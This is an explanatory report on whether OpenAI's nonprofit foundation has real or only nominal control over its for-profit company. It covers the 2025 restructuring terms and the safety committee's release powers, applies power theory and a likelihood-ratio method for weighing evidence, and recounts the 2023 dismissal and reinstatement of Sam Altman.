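# Observable tests of whether a nonprofit board really controls an AI company

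## What OpenAI's nonprofit can do on paper

OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, is a business with outside investors, but a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation has legal control of it. The nonprofit chooses the company's directors, and one of the nonprofit's committees can stop the company from releasing an AI model. The stated mission of both organizations is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity.

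Most of the nonprofit's powers appear in commitments it made to two state attorneys general in October 2025. It is harder to know whether its board could use those powers against management's wishes. That doubt dates from November 2023, when the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and he returned within days.

### From nonprofit to public benefit corporation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit incorporated in Delaware. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to expand its research and bring products to market. On 28 October 2025 it completed what it calls a recapitalization. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the for-profit became OpenAI Group PBC. A PBC, or public benefit corporation, is a for-profit company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as its shareholders' interests.

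State attorneys general had a say in this because they oversee charities. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charitable assets held there. Jennings opened a review in October 2024, when OpenAI was planning to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business, a plan it later changed. Both attorneys general agreed not to object in return for a list of commitments. Bonta's terms are in a memorandum dated 27 October 2025, and Jennings's are in a statement of no objection issued the next day. The two documents, referred to here as the restructuring agreements, largely overlap.

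### Appointing and removing directors

The nonprofit controls the company through a special class of shares, Class N common stock. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the nonprofit board has the "sole power and authority" to appoint the company's directors as long as the nonprofit holds this stock. Only the nonprofit board can decide to give up the stock.

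The wording on removal is weaker, giving the nonprofit board the "power and authority" to remove company directors without the word "sole". Other shareholders can remove them too. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a group of legal advocates and a former OpenAI employee who had campaigned against the original plan, describes the rule in the company's certificate of incorporation. The nonprofit can remove a director by a vote of its own board. Shareholders can also remove a director by a two-thirds vote, but those other than the nonprofit cannot remove more than a third of the directors in any twelve months.

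Shareholders would find it hard to remove a director against the nonprofit's wishes. Removal takes two-thirds of all votes, and the nonprofit owned 26% of the company when the recapitalization closed. If every share carries one vote, supporters of a removal would need about nine-tenths of the remaining shares (two-thirds divided by 74%), and the nonprofit could block it with one ally holding a further 8% of the company. New share issues will change these figures. Even after a successful removal, only the nonprofit can fill the vacancy, although Not For Private Gain points out that shareholders could use the threat of removal against directors they think too devoted to the mission.

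The nonprofit has power over the company's directors but not directly over the chief executive, whom the company's board hires and fires. That now takes two-thirds of the company directors who are not employees, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), an e-commerce newsletter's account of court documents. Before October 2025, a simple majority of the nonprofit board was enough. The documents came from David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who was an expert witness for Elon Musk in his lawsuit against OpenAI. On this account, a nonprofit board that wanted a new chief executive but could not get two-thirds would first have to replace some of the company's directors.

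### Changes that need the nonprofit's consent

The company needs the nonprofit's prior written approval to do any of six things:

- amend its corporate governance guidelines;
- amend the article of its charter that states the mission;
- sell material assets, or enter a "deemed liquidation event", a term that usually covers mergers and sales of control;
- issue more Class N stock;
- issue or create other shares that carry a vote in the election of directors, with exceptions for some uses of Class B common stock, such as paying for acquisitions;
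- change its charter or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the holder of the Class N stock.

These approvals protect the company's structure but don't cover ordinary business such as prices, customer contracts, data center spending and executive pay. Not For Private Gain describes this as a significant downgrade from what it calls the nonprofit's management-level control of the for-profit between 2019 and 2025. The nonprofit now controls safety and security decisions and the choice of directors and, according to the paper, nothing else.

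The nonprofit can also agree to loosen its own protections. It must give California's attorney general 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change in the company's mission, a material cut in the rights of the Class N stock, or a move of either headquarters out of California. This gives the attorney general time to examine the proposal and hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. The notice requirement gives the attorney general no veto, but either side can take a dispute over the memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco.

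Under the terms, the company must give the nonprofit, free of charge, the staff, research, models and tools it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. The company must also publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. Its senior people must be available to meet the California attorney general's office every quarter, and members of the nonprofit board's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available to do so twice a year.

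### The special rule for safety and security

Directors of a public benefit corporation ordinarily balance its public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. On safety and security questions, however, OpenAI's charter requires the company's directors to consider only the mission. If they were deciding whether to postpone a model with a serious security flaw, for example, they could not count the revenue lost by a delay as a reason to release it. They may still consider revenue in other decisions, such as setting subscription prices.

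Much therefore depends on what counts as a safety or security question. The rule covers all decisions of the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee (the safety committee) and company directors' decisions on the same matters. Not For Private Gain called it regrettable that the rule does not explicitly cover other areas where profit and mission can conflict, such as lobbying. In a September 2026 update, Not For Private Gain (2026) reported that OpenAI had still not made public how it interprets "safety or security".

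### The safety committee

The safety committee started as an advisory body that included the chief executive. OpenAI (2024) announced it in May of that year. Bret Taylor, the chair of the board, led the committee, and the other directors on it were Altman, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. Five of OpenAI's technical and policy staff, including the chief scientist, were also members. Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined in June. The committee's job was to make recommendations to the full board, and its first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safeguards.

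As a result of that review, the committee became an independent oversight committee of the board, as OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced in September. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, Nakasone, and Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Altman and Taylor were no longer on it. The committee, along with the full board, could now delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with safety concerns.

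The restructuring agreements kept the safety and security committee inside the nonprofit and defined its powers. The committee oversees safety and security practices at the nonprofit and the companies the nonprofit controls, both when they develop models and when they deploy them. It can require safeguards, including halting a release. Its chair must sit on the nonprofit's board and not on the company's. The chair may attend every meeting of the company's board and that board's committees, and receives the information that company directors regularly receive, plus anything else they get on safety and security. The nonprofit must tell California's attorney general before any material change to the committee's authority.

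### Who decides whether a model goes out

By default, OpenAI's management decides whether a model is safe enough to release, under a policy called the Preparedness Framework. *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes the process. An internal Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff, assesses the model's risks and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, or someone designated in his place, then makes the decision.

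Alongside this process, company leaders brief the safety committee on the safety evaluations for major releases. The committee can step in if it is not satisfied, even if the framework's risk thresholds would permit release. According to Not For Private Gain, as of September 2026 OpenAI had not revised the framework since April 2025, and the framework did not mention the committee's right under the restructuring agreements to halt a release. OpenAI had announced in August that it would update the document.

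It is also unclear whether the company needs the committee's agreement before a release or only has to stop if the committee objects. One paragraph of the memorandum gives the committee authority to halt releases, which suggests that the company can release a model unless the committee acts. Another provides for a contract between the company and the nonprofit that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions, which suggests that the company must wait for approval. The contract would presumably settle this, but OpenAI has not published it, nor the written consent of 15 September 2024 in which the nonprofit board defined the committee's authority.

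### Ownership and votes

The nonprofit's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion at the closing, by OpenAI's figures. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The nonprofit also has a warrant, a contractual right to receive more shares if the company's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

This stake is ordinary equity, which entitles the nonprofit to a share of the company's value. The right to appoint directors comes from the Class N stock. In an ordinary corporation, the other shareholders could outvote a nonprofit that held 26%. OpenAI's nonprofit could let its stake fall to 15%, or sell all its ordinary shares, and still appoint the whole board as long as it kept the Class N stock. The size of the stake does matter in a shareholder vote to remove a director, where a smaller stake would make the nonprofit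 easier to outvote. It also determines how much money the nonprofit has to give away.

### Who sits on which board

Most of the nonprofit's directors are also directors of the company. At the recapitalization, seven people served on both boards: Taylor (who chairs both), Altman, D'Angelo, Nakasone, Seligman, the physician Sue Desmond-Hellmann and the investor Adebayo Ogunlesi. David Vélez and Robin Vince joined both boards in July 2026, which, with no departures since, brings the total to nine. Altman is the only one who works for the company. The memorandum requires a majority of the company's board to be independent of management, but that board decides who counts as independent. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on the duties of each role.

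Two directors, Kolter and Paul Christiano, sit on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. Kolter has done so since the recapitalization. Christiano was appointed in September 2026, shortly before the deadline in the restructuring agreements, which called for a second such director within a year. Both attend the company's board meetings as non-voting observers.

Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, or making AI systems act as people intend, from 2017 to 2021. He later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he would join the safety committee as well. He is also a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates advanced models, and will recuse himself there from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. If the committee's other members are the same as in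 2024, it now has five members, and D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman also sit on the company's board.

### The planned share offering

OpenAI is preparing to sell shares to the public. In June 2026 it told the Associated Press that it had filed confidential paperwork with the US Securities and Exchange Commission but had not decided on timing (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). In September it ruled out an offering that year (The National, 2026, *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks*). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in early November that the company expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

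By 1 December, OpenAI's IPO was expected in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). OpenAI was trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but it lowered both figures when investors showed less interest than it expected. In its September update, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that the nonprofit's Class N powers and the safety committee's contractual rights would survive a listing.

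## What control means and what would count as evidence of it

A nonprofit board has real control of a company if it can make the company act as the board wants when management (the chief executive and senior staff) wants something else. Its control is only nominal if it has the legal right to decide but, in a serious disagreement, would not use that right or could not enforce it. While the board and management agree, real and nominal control look the same from outside.

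Real control can be partial. A board might be able to hold back an unsafe model but not change how much the company spends on data centers. Evidence that a board can stop a product launch therefore does not necessarily show that it can replace the chief executive.

### Ownership, influence, oversight and giving

Ownership is a claim on a company's value. It often comes with votes, but the two can be separated. At OpenAI, for example, the nonprofit's power to appoint directors doesn't depend on the size of its stake.

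Influence is the ability to affect a decision but not to settle it. Large investors, important customers and senior researchers all have some. A director who talks the chief executive out of a launch has used influence. The board has control if its decision would have stopped the launch even without the chief executive's agreement.

Oversight is the right to see what the company is doing and to ask about it. Control depends on oversight, because a board can't object to plans it has never heard of. But the chair of the nonprofit's safety committee could attend every company board meeting, read every paper and still change nothing. The committee's right to halt a release is a separate power from oversight.

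Charitable giving is the easiest kind of evidence to dismiss, because the nonprofit can spend its own money on medical research or anything else that fits its purposes without management's agreement. A very large grant shows that the nonprofit is rich but has no bearing on whether the board could stop a release. If the board moved the company's own money, computers or staff to safety work, that would be stronger evidence, because management would otherwise have used them for something else.

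### Control and loyalty to the mission

A board can control a company completely and still choose profit. Its members may believe that revenue serves the mission in the long run, or they may care little about the mission. Careful managers can also pursue the mission under a board that couldn't make them do so.

A company's conduct is weak evidence of who controls it. If a company holds back a model for more safety testing, the reason may be a strong board or a cautious chief executive. If it rushes a model out, the board may be too weak to stop the release, or it may be strong and want the model out quickly.

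Real control, as defined above, does not depend on whether the board serves the mission. A nonprofit board that forced a reluctant management to release a model early would have shown real control, however bad the decision was for safety. Scholars of power have had a similar debate. The sociologist Steven Lukes at first defined power as always working against the interests of the people subject to it, but later dropped that requirement. David Baldwin's *The Faces of Power Revisited* recounts the political scientist Robert Dahl's reply to such definitions. Dahl argued that defining power and interests independently still lets us say anything we like about how they are related.

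### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) presents a mathematical model of how someone can hold the right to decide and still not decide much. A "principal" has formal authority over an "agent", and the paper's first example is a board and its management. The two must choose among several projects that look alike to anyone who hasn't studied them. For each side, at least one project would be very bad, so neither wants to pick blindly.

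The board investigates the projects and, with probability *E*, learns what all of them are worth. Management does the same and succeeds with probability *e*. A board that knows the facts picks its own favorite, whatever management proposes. If only management knows them, it recommends its own favorite, and the board approves because the proposal may also suit the board and choosing for itself might turn out worse. If neither side knows, no project goes ahead. Management's choice therefore prevails with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*, and in those cases management has real authority without formal authority.

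Suppose, with invented numbers, that the board has formal authority over all decisions but knows enough to judge only 20% of them, while management knows enough to judge 90%, and that the two probabilities are independent. The board's choice then prevails in 20% of decisions. Management's choice prevails in the 72% (0.8 × 0.9) that management can judge and the board can't. In the remaining 8%, neither knows enough to judge, and nothing happens.

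Open conflict would be much rarer than this. As Aghion and Tirole point out, formal authority changes the outcome only when both sides know the facts, because a management with no view of its own would accept the board's suggestion anyway. In the example, both sides know the facts in 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% of decisions. If they want different things in 30% of those, the board overrules management in 0.18 × 0.3 = 5.4% of all decisions. An outsider counting overrulings would find few, even though this board gets its way whenever it knows the facts.

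The 20% isn't fixed, because finding out takes effort. If *B* is the value to the board of its favorite project, and management's favorite is worth on average a fraction *α* of that, the benefit to the board of knowing the facts is (1 − *αe*) × *B*. With *e* at 0.9, this is 19% of *B* if management's choices suit the board well (*α* = 0.9) and 73% if they suit it badly (*α* = 0.3). A board that rarely looks closely may therefore trust its management, rightly or wrongly.

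Aghion and Tirole list several conditions that shift real authority toward the agent. One is overload, because a board with too many subjects to follow learns less about each. Another is urgency, because checking takes time and delay costs money. A board that first sees a release plan shortly before the launch date will probably approve it. In the model, an agent whose aims differ greatly from the principal's also has reason to withhold what it knows, because a better-informed principal would overrule it more often. That is a concern at OpenAI, where company leaders brief the safety committee on their own models.

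Control also depends on whether the principal must approve a project before it starts or can only stop it afterward. In a variant that Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation, the agent can start a project without permission and the principal can stop it later, at some loss. The principal then steps in only when letting the project continue would do more harm than stopping it. OpenAI's published terms don't make clear whether a release needs the safety committee's approval or can go ahead unless the committee objects. A committee with the same views would probably block fewer releases under the second arrangement.

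To encourage initiative, a principal may also leave small matters to the agent and overrule it only on important ones. Aghion and Tirole distinguish this from rubber-stamping, in which the principal approves because it doesn't know enough to overrule the agent. An outsider who watches only routine decisions can't tell the two apart.

Aghion and Tirole suggest measuring real authority by counting how often superiors overrule subordinates, correcting for proposals that subordinates never make because they expect a refusal. They also suggest looking at who benefits from decisions and whom others in the organization try to win over. They offer these measures as starting points and did not test them.

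Their basic model assumes that the principal can always reverse the agent's decision. In practice, a board may know the facts, object and give an order that doesn't hold, so even a well-informed board's control can be nominal. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, nearly 670 of about 700 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned and the board resigned (Fan and Nguyen, 2025, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*). The board had the legal right to dismiss him, but he was back within five days.

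### Rights that the holder can use

Accountants face the same problem when they decide whether one organization controls another and so should include the other in its accounts. They use International Financial Reporting Standard 10 (IFRS 10), which the European Union adopted in *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1254/2012* (2012). Under IFRS 10, an investor has power over a company if its existing rights give it "the current ability to direct" the activities that most affect the company's returns, even if it has never used that power. A history of directing the company is helpful but not conclusive evidence. The full definition of control also requires that the investor gain or lose from the company's performance, which matters for accounts but not for the question here.

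Only "substantive" rights count toward power, meaning rights that the holder has the practical ability to exercise. The Australian Accounting Standards Board's version of the guidance, AASB's *Appendix B*, lists barriers that can keep a right from being substantive. Among them are:

- financial penalties or incentives that would deter the holder;
- conditions that narrowly limit when the holder can act;
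- no way for the holder to get the information it needs;
- no other managers willing or able to do the job;
- a need for many parties to agree, with no workable way for them to act together.

The events of November 2023 resemble the fourth barrier, except that most of the workforce threatened to leave with the manager. The last barrier counts somewhat in the nonprofit's favor, because under the guidance a right to remove managers is more likely to be substantive when an independent board holds it than when many separate investors do.

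The holder of a right must also be able to use it when decisions need to be made. In one of the guidance's examples, a majority shareholder has to wait 30 days for a special meeting but still has power, because it can change the company's policies at that meeting. A month may be too long in other settings. If the nonprofit board had to replace some of the company's directors before it could get a new chief executive, it could use its right to change the company's general direction but not to stop a launch planned for the following week.

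IFRS 10 distinguishes power from "protective" rights, which guard the holder's interests without letting it run the company. An investor with only protective rights does not have control. These rights concern fundamental changes to the company or apply in exceptional circumstances. One example is a lender's right to stop a borrower from selling the building that secures the loan.

Several of the nonprofit's powers look protective by this standard, such as its right to refuse a change to the charter's statement of the mission. Its right to appoint and remove the company's directors is closer to a right that can confer power. The safety committee's right to halt releases is harder to classify. It looks protective if the committee would use it only in an emergency, although under the guidance not every right reserved for exceptional circumstances is protective. If the committee examines each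 major release and can realistically refuse, the right affects a central part of the business, but it is still only a right to block. Under the guidance, a right to block important decisions can prevent another party from having control, so the committee could deny management full control of releases without gaining any say over what the company builds next.

An outsider can use this rule to examine a right before anyone has exercised it. But practical ability is a matter of judgment, and some of the largest barriers, such as staff loyalty to the chief executive, do not appear in any legal document.

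### Who prevails when preferences differ

Another approach is to look at what happens when people disagree. Robert Dahl's *The Concept of Power* (1957) says that *A* has power over *B* to the extent that *A* can "get B to do something that B would not otherwise do", a definition political scientists still start from. A police officer who makes drivers turn off their route has power over them. If a man on a street corner commands them to keep to the right and they do, he has no power over them, because they would have done so anyway.

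Dahl measured power as the difference between two probabilities. In his example, a student has a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If his professor threatens to fail him unless he reads it, the chance rises to 99%. The professor's power over the student's holiday reading is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. A polite request that left the chance at 1% would show no power.

The same calculation works for a board. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company would delay a certain release with probability 0.05 if its board said nothing and 0.85 if the board demanded a delay. The board's power over that decision is the difference, 0.80. If the demand left the probability at 0.05, the board's power would be zero, even if the charter gave it authority over releases.

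Dahl also distinguished the base, means and scope of a person's power. The base is the resources they can draw on, and it is passive until they use it. The means are how they use those resources, and the scope is the range of behavior they can affect. OpenAI's Class N stock and the safety committee's right to halt releases are bases. The means would be a vote, an order or a threat, and the scope has to be established separately for each subject.

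The order of events matters because it is easy to mistake agreement for power. Dahl imagined a corporation whose top officials always obey the new policies its president announces, but where the head of sales had proposed every one of those policies to the president beforehand. His own study of influence in the US Senate, which used voting records, had a similar weakness. A senator who always guessed how the majority would vote, and voted the same way, would rank among the most powerful members. Dahl called this the chameleon problem. A board that approves everything management proposes would look just as powerful, since the company would always do what the board had voted for.

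Dahl applied the approach in *Who Governs?* (1961), a study of New Haven, Connecticut. He examined decisions on urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations, and measured influence partly by who managed to start or veto proposals. Baldwin recounts that the most influential people differed from one subject to another. Power shows most clearly when one side wins an open conflict, but Steven Lukes (2012) wrote in an encyclopedia article that power is a capacity, so someone can have it without exercising it. Dahl's critics objected that his method misses disputes that powerful people keep from coming up.

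Dahl objected in *A Critique of the Ruling Elite Model* (1958) that a theory of secret rulers is very hard to disprove. If the visible leaders turn out not to be in charge, a believer can say that a hidden group controls them, and if that group isn't in charge either, that another controls it. Dahl also complained that two leading writers on American elites had not tested their claims against a range of specific cases. G. William Domhoff, who defended one of the two writers, replied that Dahl was turning an argument about substance into an argument about method.

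Defenders and skeptics of a nonprofit board's control can both interpret events to fit their view. A defender can attribute every careful decision to the board's quiet persuasion, and a skeptic can dismiss every override as something management had secretly agreed to. The best protection against this is to decide in advance what would count as evidence for or against control.

### What makes an event telling

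The board overrides management when it changes what management had decided or was about to do. An override is good evidence of real control if it meets four conditions.

- The two sides disagreed. Otherwise the company would have acted the same way without the board. The best evidence is a record of what management wanted that dates from before the board stepped in.
- The board caused the outcome. Technical problems, bad publicity, investors and courts can all change a company's plans.
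- The outcome cost the company something, such as revenue, time, an important executive or its lead over a competitor. A management that doesn't really answer to its board can afford to give way on small things, and may find it useful to do so. It has much more reason to resist when a lot is at stake.
- The outcome lasted. If the company goes back to its original plan a few days later, the board was able to give an order but not to make it hold.

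How long a decision must hold to count as having "lasted" depends on the decision. A dismissal should hold long enough for a successor to take over and run the company. A halted release should stay halted until the company has fixed the problem or dropped the model. A two-week delay followed by the release of an unchanged model would achieve very little.

A serious dispute can be just as informative when the board loses. If the board demanded something costly and management refused without consequence, that is strong evidence that the board's control was only nominal, at least on that subject and at that time.

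### Hard cases

Suppose management decides to delay a model for safety reasons, and the board then votes for the delay. Even if the delay is expensive and lasts for months, the vote is no evidence that the board could have imposed it, because nobody disagreed. The case would be different if management had proposed the delay only because it expected the board to insist on one. To show such an anticipated reaction, an outsider would need evidence of what management would otherwise have done.

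A board's influence is hard to isolate when a regulator forces the company to change. OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business while Delaware's attorney general was reviewing the plan, but an outsider couldn't tell from this alone how much the nonprofit board contributed. Dahl's measure still applies if the regulator is present in both cases being compared. Suppose the company would have given in to the regulator with probability 0.90 if the board had stayed neutral, and 0.95 if the board had also insisted. The board's own power over the outcome is then only 0.05. If the probability with a neutral board were 0.30 instead, the board's power would be 0.65.

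Control is harder to judge when the two boards share most of their members. At OpenAI, nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. If the nonprofit board overruled the company's board, most of the directors would be overruling themselves, so a public dispute is unlikely whether the nonprofit is strong or weak. Under the accounting guidance, a shared majority like this can be evidence that the parent controls the subsidiary, in the sense that it can direct it. It doesn't show whether the directors will put the nonprofit's purposes first.

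The disagreement to look for is therefore between the directors and management. If the shared directors dismiss a chief executive who wants to stay, they have shown that they control management, whichever board they were acting on. They have not necessarily shown that the nonprofit structure mattered, since any company's board might dismiss a chief executive for dishonesty or poor results. Evidence that the structure mattered would have to come from a decision that an ordinary company's board would be unlikely to make, such as giving up a profitable release for the sake of the mission.

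### How far an event should change an opinion

Some of these events are stronger evidence than others, and a likelihood ratio measures how strong each one is. It is the probability of seeing the event if the board has real control, divided by the probability of seeing it if the board's control is nominal. A ratio well above 1 favors real control, a ratio well below 1 favors nominal control, and a ratio near 1 is weak evidence either way.

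All the numbers in the table are invented to show the method. The probabilities are for what an outsider might see in a single year, assuming that control is either real or nominal.

| What an outsider sees in a year | Probability under real control | Probability under nominal control | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A costly, lasting override | 0.10 | 0.005 | 20 |
| No such override | 0.90 | 0.995 | about 0.9 |
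| A cheap concession to the board | 0.40 | 0.30 | about 1.3 |
| The board approves management's plans | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1 |

The 0.10 is low because serious disagreements are rare even where the board is strong, and because many stay private. The 0.005 is above zero because an outsider can misread events. For example, management might have been ready to give up a project anyway and let the board take the credit.

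Multiplying a ratio by the starting odds gives the updated odds. Someone who thinks real and nominal control equally likely starts at odds of 1 to 1. After a costly override, the odds are 20 to 1, or about a 95% probability that control is real. After a year without one, they are about 0.9 to 1, or roughly 47%. A skeptic who started at 20% would move to 83% after an override and to about 18% after a year without one. The absence of an override is therefore only weak evidence against real control, even though a visible override is strong evidence for it.

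Each additional quiet year is weak evidence against real control. If the years were independent, three of them would lower the first observer's probability of real control from 50% to about 43%, and it would take about 30 to cancel out a single override. This probably overstates the evidence, because the years are not independent. Even under real control, one quiet year makes the next more likely if management has learned what the board will accept or if the board trusts the chief executive.

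A year with no visible override would be stronger evidence of nominal control if more of the board's decisions were public. Suppose that better records raised the chance of seeing an override in a given year to 0.40 under real control and 0.02 under nominal control. Seeing an override would still be 20 times as likely under real control as under nominal control, but seeing none would be about 0.6 times as likely, down from about 0.9.

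A board's defeat is much stronger evidence than silence. Suppose an outsider knows that the board demanded a costly change and that management refused. If management would win such a dispute with probability 0.20 under real control and 0.95 under nominal control, the likelihood ratio for a management victory is about 0.21. That victory would lower an observer's probability of real control from 50% to about 17%.

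The likelihood ratio for an override depends most on the probability that a board with only nominal control would appear to override management, which is also the hardest number to estimate. If such a board would appear to win a costly dispute in 2% of years instead of 0.5%, the ratio falls from 20 to 5. Doubts about whether the board caused the outcome, or whether management really objected, matter because they raise this probability.

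## Dismissing the chief executive

A board of directors oversees the people who run an organization day to day. Its main means of control is choosing the chief executive and replacing one who serves badly. David Schizer, a Columbia law professor and Elon Musk's paid expert witness, told a jury in May 2026 that this is a particularly important duty of a nonprofit's board. He said a board may properly dismiss a chief executive who isn't advancing the mission, according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra.

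Much of a board's other authority depends on its power to dismiss the chief executive, who has little to fear from ignoring a board that can't do so. Dismissals are also easier to observe than most board decisions, because they are usually public and have a date. Few chief executives want to be fired, so a dismissal normally shows that the board and the chief executive disagreed.

OpenAI's nonprofit board has dismissed its chief executive once, when it removed Sam Altman in November 2023. Several of the people involved later testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit, so the evidence is unusually detailed. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of abandoning OpenAI's charitable purpose. According to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*, the jury decided on 18 May 2026 that Musk had sued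 too late, and the judge accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims. The court therefore never ruled on whose account of November 2023 was right. The witnesses were recalling events from years earlier, and some had a financial interest in OpenAI.

### How the board reached its decision

In 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board had direct authority over the chief executive, Sam Altman, and could dismiss him by a simple majority. In a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Sam Altman*), Altman recalled that the board had shrunk from nine members to six over about a year, and that the directors then couldn't agree on whom to add. Three of the six worked for OpenAI: Altman, Greg Brockman (who chaired the board) and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for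 Security and Emerging Technology.

The smaller board made Altman's dismissal possible. Sutskever testified in a pretrial deposition on 1 October 2025 that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*). He said it hadn't seemed feasible until several departures left a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. Even then, the three outside directors held only half the seats, so they needed Sutskever's vote.

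Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo at the outside directors' request. He began by accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of turning his executives against one another. Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent it only to the three outside directors, as a disappearing email. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away.

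Sutskever did not check Murati's information with the other people his memo named, and he did not recall the directors discussing whether to interview those people. He called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

Toner and McCauley described similar concerns in video testimony. Toner said there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behavior involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). McCauley said the directors had "real doubts" that they could trust what Altman told them. Shivon Zilis, who had left the board before the dismissal, testified that directors had been extremely concerned that OpenAI had released ChatGPT without any communication with the board.

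Management was also thinking about changing the board. In October 2023 Toner published an article that criticized OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised its rival Anthropic. Sutskever testified that he discussed with Altman whether to ask her to leave the board, and that at one point he supported the idea.

### From dismissal to reinstatement

On Friday 17 November the board announced that it had dismissed Altman. It said that his lack of candor had hindered "its ability to exercise its responsibilities" and that it no longer had confidence in him. The announcement (OpenAI, 2023) named Murati interim chief executive. The board also removed Brockman as its chair but expected him to stay at the company. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023), he left the same day, as did three others, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki.

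Altman said on the podcast that he accepted the decision at first and began thinking about starting a smaller research effort. On Friday evening, OpenAI's executives told him they were going to fight the decision. By Saturday morning, he said, two directors had called to ask whether he would talk about coming back.

The executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. He testified that he could imagine her being right in some extreme circumstances, but not in those.

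That weekend the directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever opposed it and found the other directors "a lot more supportive". The talks ended quickly after Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

Murati, the board's choice to replace Altman, testified that he had created chaos and at times deceived her, but that she had still wanted him to remain chief executive. She had also pressed the directors for a fuller explanation of his dismissal. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) quotes her fear that the company was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". On Sunday evening the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming service Twitch.

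Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, then announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department, Good Morning America reported. Most of OpenAI's staff threatened to follow them. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of Bloomberg reporting, puts the number at more than 700 of about 770, slightly above the count given earlier. Sutskever changed sides and signed a letter supporting Altman's return. He testified that he did so to keep the company from being destroyed.

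On 21 November, four days after the dismissal, the board agreed to take Altman back. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left. D'Angelo stayed on, and Bret Taylor joined as chair, along with the economist Larry Summers. In *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*, Altman and Taylor told the staff that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on the board. Altman added that OpenAI had lost no employees.

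Altman had made new directors a condition of his return, but he did not choose all of them. By his account, the outgoing directors had suggested Summers, and he had suggested Taylor before that weekend. He did not get his board seat back until March 2024.

### The outside review

In December 2023 a committee of Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings in March 2024 and announced that the board had full confidence in Altman and Brockman.

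WilmerHale concluded that the board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or its statements to investors and customers. The firm found that the board's public statement had given its reasons accurately. It also found that the board had acted within its "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

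The lawyers also criticized how the board dismissed Altman. It had moved quickly, without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving him a chance to respond. The board had expected the dismissal to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilize the company.

These findings deserve partial trust. Taylor and Summers had joined the board as part of the agreement that brought Altman back, although Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt their independence. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) noted that OpenAI released only the summary, so outsiders can't check how the lawyers weighed conflicting accounts.

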